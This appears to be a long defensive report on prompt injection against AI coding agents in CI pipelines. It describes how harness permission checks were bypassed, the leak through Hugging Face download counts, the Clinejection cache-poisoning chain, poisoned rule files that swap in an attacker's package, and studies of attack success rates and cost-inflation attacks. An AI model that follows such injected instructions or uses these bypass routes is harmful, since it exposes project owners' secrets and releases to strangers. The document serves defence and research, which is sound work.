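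Meged got past the protections in Claude Code's action three times, finding a new route after Anthropic patched each of the first two. The harness ran 23 checks on every shell command, but one check treated a Git option as harmless text even though Git uses it as the location of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the shell, Meged extracted secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically. His last route used Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The harness had approved the site in advance for fetching pages, and the site shows a public download count for each repository. Requesting certain files in a repository counts as a download, so an injected instruction could make the agent request such files from repositories the attacker controlled, and the attacker could read the stolen data from the counts.

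The public catalogue of software flaws lists this last route as CVE-2026-54316. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes only the leak through download counts, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163, though press summaries use the number for the whole series. Intruder, a service that tracks such records, shows a medium severity score of 6.0 from the advisory on GitHub and a critical score of 9.1 from the US government's database, which uses an older version of the scale. The lower score is for an attack that needs some user involvement and only reads data, while the higher one is for an attack that needs no user and can also alter data. The higher score is right that an unattended job involves no user, but the flaw as MITRE describes it leaks data without altering any.

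Google gave the Gemini CLI flaw the maximum score, 10.0. Its advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two faults. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, even if the folder came from a stranger's pull request. Those settings could run an attacker's code without the attacker having to mislead the model. The second fault was in the mode that runs tools without asking for approval. A project could list which shell commands to allow, but in this mode the harness ignored the details of the list, so allowing one harmless command allowed any command. Witts adds that Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read them from the parent process, much as in Guan's attack on Copilot.

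After Google's fix in version 0.39.1, jobs that relied on automatic trust don't load their settings until someone marks the folder as trusted. According to the advisory, some jobs "may fail silently" once the harness applies their lists of permitted commands. Under the advisory's guidance, owners of jobs that read strangers' text should harden the workflow before marking the folder as trusted, but an owner in a hurry could easily skip the hardening.

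In OpenAI's case, a workflow looked for duplicate issues in two passes over the same folder. An instruction in an issue could make the agent write to AGENTS.md, the rule file, during the first pass. The second pass had more privileges and loaded the rule file at the start, as Codex always does, so the attacker's text would be among the project's own instructions. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs, and *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. This fixes only OpenAI's repository, so other companies that run two passes over one folder have to make the same change themselves. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

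In most of these attacks, the model followed a stranger's instruction, and the harness then let that instruction reach something that the settings seemed to rule out. Vendors can patch the flaws in the harness one by one, but there seem to be many of them. RyotaK alone says he has reported around 50 ways past Claude Code's permission system. It is therefore safer for an owner to remove a tool that the job doesn't need than to rely on the harness to detect every dangerous use of it. Meged's advice is to "read the defaults, not the documentation", and to check which later component relies on each label such as "safe" or "read-only".

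### Clinejection, the case that reached users

Cline is an open-source coding agent that its developers say has more than 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The issue's title went directly into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. Aikido, another security company, had publicly described this combination as dangerous. Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that he found the vulnerability in late December and notified Cline on 1 January.

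The job had little direct access. Its GITHUB_TOKEN could read the code but not change it, and the only stored secret it could reach directly was the model's API key. The job was dangerous because it could write to the cache, where GitHub keeps packages from earlier jobs so that later ones run faster. Every workflow on a project's main branch can write to the same cache, even if its file never mentions caching. Cline's nightly release job took packages from that cache and held the credentials for publishing Cline.

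Instructions in an issue title could therefore make the agent run an attacker's code, and that code could replace the cached packages with altered ones. The nightly job would use the altered packages a few hours later and expose its credentials to the attacker. GitHub had made the replacement much quicker in November 2025 by changing when it clears out a full cache. The credentials for nightly releases also worked for production releases, because two of the marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release. Cline's workflow for production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the npm credential could publish to npm without using that workflow.

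Khan demonstrated only the first step. He used a private copy of the project and his own API key, and the agent ran his test code in every attempt. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's public workflow files and from the use of the same cache technique on other projects. He had already released a tool for that technique.

Someone else seems to have carried out the whole chain. Khan noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February 2026, similar to those his own tool leaves behind. After five weeks without an answer from Cline, he published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told him that they held working credentials for Cline. He told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all of its credentials.

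Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that a developer had deleted the wrong npm credential, and that the management page they checked showed no active ones. On 17 February, somebody used the credential that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change besides the version number was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The incident did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which most of its users have.

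The unauthorised release and the vulnerability that could have led to it are both certain, but the link between them is an inference. Neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that carried the instruction, and Khan says only that the sorting job was the most obvious way in. Still, the traces in the nightly jobs and the anonymous message make the inference strong. Researchers judged that users suffered little harm. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that OpenClaw isn't malicious and that the installation did not start its background service. But whoever held the credential chose the contents of the package and could have included a password stealer.

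Cline has since removed its AI sorting jobs, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache, and replaced its stored npm credential with a short-lived proof of identity that GitHub issues to each run. It now also tests that an old credential has stopped working. Cline says that giving a shell to an agent that reads strangers' text is equivalent to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Reviewing a job that labels issues

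Suppose the two developers of the gym's booking site want an agent to label each new issue as a bug, a question or a request. They can review the plan in the order an attack would travel:

| Check | Unsafe setting | Safer setting | What the safer one costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any account or bot can start the job | A developer starts it on a batch of new issues | Issues wait for a label |
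| Text read | The title, the body, every comment and any linked page, fetched live | The title and body as they stood at the trigger, without text the browser hides | The agent misses details that people add later |
| Tools | A shell, file reading, web access and issue editing | None: the model returns one word, and ordinary code checks it against the list of labels | The agent cannot look at the code or search for duplicates |
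| Credentials | Write access to the code, and every secret the project stores | A model API key that nothing else uses, with label changes left to a separate job that has no model | A second job and another key to look after |
| Shared caches and files | The release job reuses cached packages, or a later job loads files the agent could write | The release job installs everything afresh, and only the chosen label passes between jobs | Releases take a few minutes longer |
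| Ability to publish | A stored credential that works for test and production versions alike | Short-lived proof of identity, a developer's approval, and a separate package for test versions | Releases wait for a person, and testers must switch packages |

The trigger is the row where the developers might reasonably accept the unsafe setting, because the job is meant to label issues immediately. Starting the job by hand would protect them less than they might expect, because a developer who skims an issue in the browser doesn't see its hidden text. If they leave the trigger open, they have to rely on the settings in the other five rows for protection.

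Removing the model's tools gives the most protection. Without them, the model cannot read its own API key, and if it is misled, it can only choose the wrong label. Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets and a means of changing things or sending data out. A model without tools has only the untrusted input. A team that needs the model to search for duplicates could limit the search to issues in its own repository, though the results would also be text that strangers wrote. The Hacker News (2026) advises that any job outsiders can start should have access to no secrets except the model's API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN.

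The release job must not read from the cache, because any code that runs in the labelling job can write to it. Removing caching from the labelling workflow's file would not help, since code in that job could still write to the cache. Similarly, a later agent that works in the same folder needs a fresh copy of the project, because the earlier agent may have changed the rule files.

A short-lived proof of identity leaves no stored credential to steal, but GitHub issues it to the release job whatever code that job is running, so altered packages in the job could still publish a release. RyotaK showed that, in Claude Code's action, an injected instruction could extract the values a job uses to request such a proof. The release job therefore also needs a clean installation and a developer's approval.

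If every setting except the trigger is the safer one, a stranger who takes over the model can mislabel an issue. They can also open a thousand issues, and the gym pays for a model call on each one.

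## Measuring how often injected instructions succeed

An agent that reads an injected instruction may ignore it, so researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for coding agents range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in test methods, so an agent's owner needs to know how a test was run to interpret its result.

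### What an attack success rate counts

The rate at which injections succeed against a single model can vary with the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. VentureBeat took four rates from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker who could make 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

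Some testers measure success rates by attempt, and others by scenario. A scenario combines a task with an attacker's goal, and it counts as broken if any attempt on it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports a rate of 9.26% by attempt and 78% by scenario (31 of 40) on one coding test. The rates differ because the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The attempt rate is closer to the risk from one planted issue, while the scenario rate is closer to the risk from somebody who can keep filing issues until one works.

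Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the defence, and usually succeeds more often. A fixed list of test prompts only measures resistance to attacks that somebody has already written, and Anthropic warns that such lists can give "a false sense of security".

The result can also change a great deal depending on what was tested and what counted as success. The tester may have run the model alone or the whole product, with its filters and permission prompts. An attack may count as successful when the agent tries to follow the injected instruction, or only when a fake key reaches the tester's server.

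### How small rates add up

Suppose an injected instruction succeeds in 0.1% of exposures, where an exposure is one occasion on which the agent reads hostile text. If exposures are independent, the probability that the injection fails in all of 1,000 exposures is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For a success rate p and n exposures, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. It passes one half after 693 exposures at a 0.1% success rate, and after 69 at 1%.

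The exponent n counts only the hostile texts the agent reads. If the agent for the gym's booking site reads 10,000 issues and comments in a year and ten of them are hostile, n is 10 and the chance is about 1%. A vendor with millions of sessions a day has a far larger n at the same rate.

Real exposures are often not independent, because successes cluster. If each attempt on Fable 5.1 had independently had a 9.26% chance of success, the chance of all 200 attempts on a scenario failing would have been about four in a billion. All 200 failed in nine of the 40 scenarios, so the success rate must have varied widely between scenarios.

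Clustering makes the formula overstate the chance of at least one success. In the extreme case, one hostile text in a thousand works every time and the others never work. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but an attacker who sends one of these texts to 1,000 identical agents has only a 0.1% chance of compromising any of them, and a text that compromises one will compromise them all. Anthropic gives the example of one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent that summarises it. A company that runs many copies of one agent should therefore expect long periods with no successful attacks and, occasionally, many successful attacks at once.

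If an attacker learns from failures, the success rate rises from one attempt to the next and the formula instead understates the risk. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of the product, so the first attempt the owner sees may be the best of several hundred. The person Microsoft caught rehearsing on a copied repository may have been practising this way.

### AIShellJack and the figure of 85%

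*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) introduced AIShellJack, the framework behind the rule-file attacks on Copilot and Cursor mentioned earlier. It combines each planted instruction with an ordinary coding task and records which commands the agent executes. Its 314 payloads (the attacker's texts) cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do. The commands came from an open-source library that companies use to test their security monitoring.

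Liu and colleagues ran the payloads on Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102, in five real codebases, with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor's automatic choice of model. They counted an attack as successful if the agent executed the intended command or a close variant. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

The researchers assumed that the developer had let the agent run commands without confirmation, as many developers do. A permission prompt would have stopped some of the attacks, but the instructions were plainly worded and undisguised, so a more determined attacker might have done better. Removing the agent's terminal did not fully solve the problem, because an instruction could make the agent write the harmful call into source code that the developer would later run. The tests used products and models from 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

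Maloyan and Namiot cite AIShellJack in their January 2026 review of 78 studies and 18 defences. They say its success rates vary by the attacker's goal, from 41% for lasting access to 84% for data theft, whereas Liu and colleagues describe the same range as variation across editors and models. The review's best-known figure, a success rate above 85%, should also be read carefully because it refers to two different things.

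In the review's abstract, the 85% figure is the success rate of adaptive attacks against the best defences. The evidence is mostly a single study by Nasr and colleagues, from which the review lists six detectors that attackers bypassed at rates between 78% and 93%. The plain average of the six rates is 86%, but only three are above 85%. Elsewhere in the review, the figure comes from a benchmark of attacks on MCP, where more than 85% of attack types compromised at least one of the platforms tested. The benchmark counts an attack as a full success even if it failed on every platform except one, so the figure gives little information about any particular platform.

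Neither number is a pooled result from the 78 studies, and Maloyan and Namiot did not repeat any of the experiments. They also report 18 defences and 42 attack techniques in the abstract but 12 and 31 in the list of contributions. An average across all 78 studies would in any case have mixed chatbots with coding agents, and models from 2021 with models from 2026.

The reported bypass rates for the six detectors were below 12%, and some were below 5%, before anyone adapted an attack to them. The gap between those rates and the rates under adapted attacks is a good reason to distrust a defence that its maker has tested only on a fixed list of attacks. It doesn't measure the chance that a planted issue will hijack a developer's agent today.

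### Vendors' results for newer models

Anthropic publishes injection results in its system cards, using tests run by the security company Gray Swan. One is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with model developers. It collects attacks that people submitted in public competitions. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers broke through to Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, against 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, on a version with 28 scenarios. The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, 670 of them new to Anthropic's reporting:

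| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | | | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | | | 24% to 53% |

The measured success rate of injected instructions against Opus 5 more than doubled in two months because the test became harder, while the model stayed the same. For Fable 5.1, most successful injections occurred when the model was controlling a graphical interface, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding.

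Anthropic leaves out models that participants in those contests had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then measure resistance to attacks written for other models. Gray Swan tested Claude without its special protections against injection, while other companies' public services may have included theirs.

Gray Swan's coding test is harder. Its attacker, a trained system called Shade, practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models before attacking the newer ones. The results below are for models with extended thinking, meaning they reason before they answer. "Probes" are detectors that inspect tool returns before the model acts on them.

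| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1, which did best on the competition attacks, did far worse here than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap to a different safeguard, Fable's classifiers that look for misuse in hacking and biology. When one of them flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place. In this test Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable answered itself.

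Those 369 requests are weak evidence that Fable resists injection. The classifier did not flag them as hacking, so they may have contained the milder attacks. The attacker had also trained on earlier Claude models, possibly including Opus 4.8, but never on Fable 5.1. When a developer chooses Fable, requests can go to either model, so the relevant rate is the combined 9.26%, or 2.05% with the probes on. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

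Figures from different cards are hard to compare, even for one model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June card, Fable 5 scored 0.41% on adaptive coding attacks and Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%. By September the figure for Fable 5 was 9.70%. Switching to Opus 4.8 can explain only part of that rise, since Opus 4.8 scored much lower than that in June, so something else in the test probably changed too. Gray Swan has also corrected an error in earlier cards, where some runs labelled "without thinking" had thinking turned on.

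Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card, which Mowshowitz goes through part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again covers prompt injection. Anthropic had announced in September that its main coding test would become a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and that this version reaches high absolute attack success rates. A higher rate for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 could therefore show that the model got worse only if both were tested against the same attacker with the same safeguards.

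GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 came out after the September comparison, and their predecessors' scores do not apply to them. To choose between vendors, an owner needs results from a single test of all the candidates. Outside researchers have also shown attacks that work in scenarios a vendor had not tested.

### The same words in a different place

Two academic studies from 2026 found much higher success rates than Anthropic did. In *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls a running part of the software that the victim's agent has to use, such as the server behind an app. The agent's job is to repair a failing test. When it calls the server, the server returns an error message containing an instruction disguised as repair advice.

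The researchers built the same small to-do-list app in four programming languages and tested ten attack goals on five models, with 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. A trial counted as a success only if the agent completed the action. If the goal was to steal a key, for example, the exact fake key had to reach the researchers' server.

These numbers come from a test whose conditions favored the attacker. The agents had no step limit and ran commands without human approval, and the models, which included GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were smaller or older than those in Anthropic's September card. The app was also tiny, and Fu and colleagues do not expect the same rates in production systems.

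Their most useful experiment kept the attacker's text identical to the last byte and changed only where the agent met it:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A document about debugging | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log connected with the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| The error returned by the agent's own call | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each percentage comes from only 45 trials, but the differences are too large to be chance. They help explain why fake error reports and failed installations worked so well in the earlier cases. An agent that has just caused an error is looking for a way to fix it. An owner who tests only with instructions hidden in documents could measure a 2% success rate while injections delivered another way succeed 98% of the time.

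Commercial harnesses lowered the attack success rate somewhat. On the Python version, it fell from 84.7% in the plain research harness to 61.3% in Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. These averages combine goals that always succeeded, such as deleting the record of what the agent had done, with goals that never did, such as loosening the permissions on a file. When the researchers reworded three of the attacks that had mostly failed, success rose to between 33% and 73% in Codex and to 40% in Claude Code, apparently because the products had reacted more to the wording than to the action.

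### Rule files that swap one package for another

Language models sometimes import packages that don't exist, an error called package hallucination. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a version that an attacker causes deliberately. The attacker publishes a real package with a name close to a popular one, then shares a rule file containing an instruction to use it. Their program, PackHallu, tests drafts of that instruction on a stand-in agent and revises them. The packages in the experiments were harmless copies on a private server.

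The main test used the open-source agent OpenHands with five open models, on programming tasks that call for one of five popular packages. On average, the agent imported the attacker's package in 79.29% of the tasks where it would normally have imported the real one. The attacker's package ran in 67.68% of the tasks where the real one would normally have run. A hand-written instruction achieved only 15% and 11%, which suggests that a low score can result largely from a lack of effort by the attacker.

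Wang and colleagues then tried the same instructions on other products without revising them further. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 imported the wrong package in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the package, and Cursor did so in 69% to 98%. The average fell to 18.60% on tasks that required changes across an existing codebase. The researchers think the surrounding code diluted the instruction. Most professional work is more like these tasks, but the study included only 43 of them.

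They also examined all 87 of Claude Code's attempts at tasks that needed the numpy package. The attack succeeded in 27. In three of these, the agent recognised the instruction as an injection and followed it anyway, apparently because rule files carry authority. In another 33, the agent tried to import the attacker's package, found it wasn't installed, and went back to numpy. The test rightly counts these as failures, but if the package had already been installed, as many as 60 of the 87 attempts might have succeeded.

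### What training, classifiers and defensive prompts change

Training changes how likely the model is to obey text from a source that should have little authority. The model's maker does the training, so a customer who rents the model can influence this only by choosing a different one. That choice can matter a lot, as the differences between models in the Copilot CLI case showed. Wang and colleagues found that, with the harness held fixed, models that solved more of the programming tasks also followed the poisoned rule file more often, probably because they follow instructions more faithfully. Choosing the most capable model is therefore not a safe rule. Rule files are also hard to address through training, because the agent is supposed to obey them.

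An input classifier is meant to keep hostile text from reaching the model, without changing the model itself. Anthropic's probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each. In Claude Code's default mode, an attack also has to get past the classifier that reviews actions.

Classifiers do worst on text that normally consists of instructions, such as rule files. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 ordinary rule files and 100 poisoned ones. One detector missed every poisoned file. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to judge files, missed 20% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 34% of the ordinary ones. Maloyan and Namiot cite an earlier evaluation in which its error rates were below 1%. The most balanced detector missed 21% and wrongly flagged 11%. If one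 in a hundred downloaded rule files were poisoned, scanning 10,000 files with that detector would catch 79 of the 100 poisoned files and raise 1,089 false alarms. About one alarm in fifteen would be real, and people soon stop reading alarms that are usually false.

A defensive prompt is the easiest of these measures to adopt, because the owner only has to add text to the agent's standing instructions. Fu and colleagues tested two versions. With a general warning that tool returns might be misleading, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed policy that restricted whole classes of action reduced those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. But the study also paired every attack with a legitimate request for a similar action, and under the detailed policy Sonnet 4.5 completed only 60.7% of the legitimate requests. GPT-5.4-mini completed only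 20.7%, too few for it to be useful.

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated more specific policies from records of known attacks and loaded them at the start of each session. Across six models, a policy covering all the kinds of attack in the test reduced the rate of harmful execution from 67.4% to 43.6%, about the same as the 42.7% achieved with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. A policy of the same length for a single kind of attack reduced the rate to 14.5%, but the owner would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

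SkillShield's results are only indirect evidence about injection, because its test consists of harmful requests and does not isolate instructions that arrive through project files. Wu and colleagues make no claim about such instructions. They also report that the agents refused 0.14% of 731 ordinary task descriptions on safety grounds. This rate is much lower than the losses in CARI, but the two are hard to compare because the rate counts refusals rather than completed work, and few ordinary tasks come as close to a forbidden action as CARI's paired requests did.

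All three measures make an injection less likely to succeed but don't rule it out, so an owner still needs controls that block an action regardless of what the model outputs.

### Designing a test for one's own agent

Published rates can help an owner choose a model, but they were measured with other people's tools, permissions and tasks. The developers of the gym's booking site could run their own test on a disposable copy of the project. The copy should hold only fake credentials, and stand-ins should replace Sentry, GitHub and any address the agent might send data to.

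Testers define each outcome they fear so that ordinary code can check for it. For example, the code can check whether a fake payment key has reached a stand-in server, an unapproved package has appeared in the project, or a rule file has changed. An agent's statement that it ignored an instruction should not count as evidence.

The developers then put each test instruction into several channels from their inventory, since CARI's results show how much the channel matters. Four goals and four channels make 16 scenarios, and running each one 20 times makes 320 runs. Public test collections can supply the first texts. Someone who did not set up the defences should then revise the texts that fail, with a fixed number of tries. The developers should report attempts and scenarios separately.

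If no attack succeeds, the true rate may still be well above zero. For independent runs, the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs:

| Runs without a success | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even 3,000 runs without a successful injection would be compatible with the 63% risk over 1,000 exposures. Repeating one scenario also provides little information about others, so adding scenarios is usually more useful than adding repetitions. A small team can't prove that its agent is safe this way, though it can find out if the agent is easy to mislead.

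Developers should run every test with the settings they use at work, then turn off one safeguard at a time to learn which ones help. They should record which model answered each request, because an automatic setting or a fallback may have replaced the one they chose. They should repeat the tests when they switch to a new model or connect a new tool.

The same test should include ordinary work. The developers could take 40 tasks they finished last month and count how many the agent completes correctly with and without each defence. They should also include legitimate tasks that resemble the attacks, such as an issue that really does require a new package or a task that sends a report to the team's own server. Suppose a strict policy cuts successful attacks from 12 of 320 to 2, but completed tasks fall from 36 of 40 to 25. The developers would probably switch that policy off within weeks. They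 might do better to keep the agent useful and remove its network access whenever it reads text from strangers.

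## Estimating how far an attacker can raise the bill

Even if the gym's issue-labelling job has no tools, a stranger can make the gym pay for a thousand model calls by opening a thousand issues. Whether that would be a serious expense depends on the price of each call, which the developers can estimate in advance.

### From serverless functions to agents

Researchers studied denial of wallet before coding agents existed. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined it for serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions and a cloud company runs one whenever a request comes in. The company charges for each function's running time and adds capacity automatically as requests increase. A flood of requests that can take down a website on an ordinary server, which is a denial-of-service attack, instead leaves a serverless website running and raises its owner's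 bill.

An attacker can raise this bill by sending more requests, or by sending requests that take longer to process. Kelly and colleagues focused on slow attacks, because a program that sends requests at a modest rate for months looks like real traffic and stays below a firewall's rate limit. They imagined a company using such an attack against a start-up, which would pay for the fake visitors and might borrow money to expand because of them. They also noted that a hard limit on usage can turn the attack back into denial of service, since the site stops working when it reaches the limit. A coding agent on a subscription with a fixed allowance has the same weakness.

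Research on the subject has grown since then. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) found 30 distinct records in its literature search.

Someone attacking a serverless site has to send every request, but a single planted text can make an agent call the model many times. Each serverless call also costs about the same, because the function starts afresh each time. An agent's later calls process more text than its earlier ones, because the harness resends what the agent has already read.

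### How the cost of a session grows

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies three quantities that an attacker can increase: the input the harness keeps, the output the model generates, and the number of calls.

An attack on output can target the model's hidden reasoning. *OTora*, a testing framework presented at ICML 2026, increased the reasoning tokens of shopping, email and operating-system agents up to tenfold. The agents were almost as accurate as before, so a user who checked only their answers would have noticed little except the delay.

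The number of calls and the retained input work together. Suppose the first context contains P tokens and each tool return adds T tokens. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number N processes P + (N − 1)T. Over all N calls, the cumulative input is:

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The P term grows linearly with the number of calls, and the T term grows roughly with the square of that number. The formula slightly underestimates the total because it omits the model's own replies, which the harness also keeps.

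Zhang and colleagues observed this accumulation in a small experiment in which they gave an agent a three-page document search. In one session, they added 400 tokens of padding to every return, and the next three calls were larger than in a clean session by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens. In another session, they padded only the first return, and each later call was still about 404 tokens larger.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose P is 10,000 tokens, T is 2,000 and the agent makes 20 calls. The cumulative input is then 20 × 10,000 + 190 × 2,000 = 580,000 tokens, which costs $4.64. If each call returns 20,000 tokens instead, the input rises to 4 million tokens and costs $32. Neither return size is unusual. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a large page of documentation at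 about 25,000.

### What caching does to the estimate

Those prices leave out prompt caching, the discount on text that the provider has recently processed and stored. On Fable 5.2, reading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price instead of the usual tenth. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, which would be $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.2.

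In the session with 2,000-token returns, the harness stores 48,000 tokens once, for $0.48. The other 532,000 tokens are repeats, and reading them from the cache costs $0.11. The input therefore costs $0.59 instead of $4.64:

| Calls | Size of each return | Cumulative input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 tokens | 580,000 tokens | $4.64 | $0.59 |
| 20 | 20,000 tokens | 4 million tokens | $32.00 | $4.62 |
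| 40 | 2,000 tokens | 1.96 million tokens | $15.68 | $1.25 |
| 40 | 20,000 tokens | 16 million tokens | $128.00 | $10.94 |

Caching also slows the growth in cost as calls increase. Without it, doubling the calls from 20 to 40 roughly quadruples the cost of the session with large returns. With caching, the cost rises by a factor of about 2.4, because most of it comes from storing each new return once. At these prices, it takes about 100 calls before rereading old returns costs more than storing new ones.

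The discount is lost if a long test run or a lunch break outlasts the five minutes, and the harness then has to store the whole context again at the higher price. The owner can pay twice the input price to keep the text for an hour, which helps only if the session has long gaps.

Caching does not lower the price of output tokens. If the model writes 300 tokens per call, 20 calls add $0.24, but if injected text gets it to write 10,000 tokens per call, they add $8. That is more than the cost of all the cached input in the session with 20,000-token returns. One output token on Fable 5.2 now costs as much as reading 200 cached tokens, so an estimate that covers only input may miss most of the bill.

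The context window, the most text a model can receive in one call, limits how far a single session can grow. Anthropic's recent models accept a million tokens. Returns of 20,000 tokens fill that window after 50 calls, at a cumulative input cost of $200, or about $15 with caching. Returns of 2,000 tokens fill it after 496 calls, at a cumulative input cost of about $2,000, or $60 with caching. Many harnesses shorten the history before it reaches the limit, so these figures are rough ceilings for one uninterrupted session.

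Estimates like these go out of date quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had cut the price of rereading processed text by 75% with Fable 5.1. Before the cut, the 20-call session with large returns would have cost about $8.50 with caching, compared with $4.62 now. An owner should keep the formula in a spreadsheet and update the prices whenever the team changes models.

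### A ratio of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

Zhang and colleagues built six attacks and ran them, along with benign sessions, on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-235B, Mistral-Large and Nemotron-120B. In every attack, a tool that the agent was already allowed to use returned results that looked relevant but encouraged more work. Some attacks padded each result and suggested fetching another page. Others started small and grew, sent the agent from one tool to another, or asked for long written analyses.

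Across 243 runs, the highest cumulative input was 14,293 times the input of the session's first call. Among the 69 attack sessions with a list price, the most expensive cost $3.40 and the median was about $0.72. The most expensive of nine benign sessions cost $0.025. These priced sessions come from a set of 256 runs, most of which have no dollar figure, so the largest ratio and the largest bill may belong to different sessions.

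A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large bill, because the first call can be tiny. A session that starts with 100 tokens and makes 20 calls with 20,000-token returns has a cumulative input of about 3.8 million tokens, 38,020 times the first call. At Fable 5.2's price without caching, it costs $30.42. The earlier session with the same returns but a 10,000-token start has a ratio of only 400 but costs $32. Coding agents start with long contexts, so their ratios will usually be low even when an attack is expensive. With a 10,000-token start, a ratio of 14,293 would require 143 million tokens of input.

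Ordinary sessions can also grow to many times the size of their first call, because every agent that uses tools accumulates history. The median ratio in benign runs ranged from 1 to 55, depending on the model, and one benign GPT-4o session reached 209. Comparing dollar costs is more useful to an account holder. The median attack session cost about 50 times as much as the median benign session, although the benign sessions worked on a different task.

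The researchers also ran a fairer comparison on two current services, using the same four-step task in the attacked and benign sessions and including caching discounts. The attack with constant padding raised the cost by 25% on one service and 31% on the other. An attack that started small cost about the same as the benign session on one service and 12% less on the other. The squared part of the formula grows little over four calls, so these results are a poor guide to the cost of an attack on an agent that works through the night.

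Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the ratio rose strongly with the average number of turns a session lasted. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs of the plainest attack ended within two turns, and their median ratio was slightly lower than that of benign runs. The attacks with growing returns kept that model working longer and reached higher ratios.

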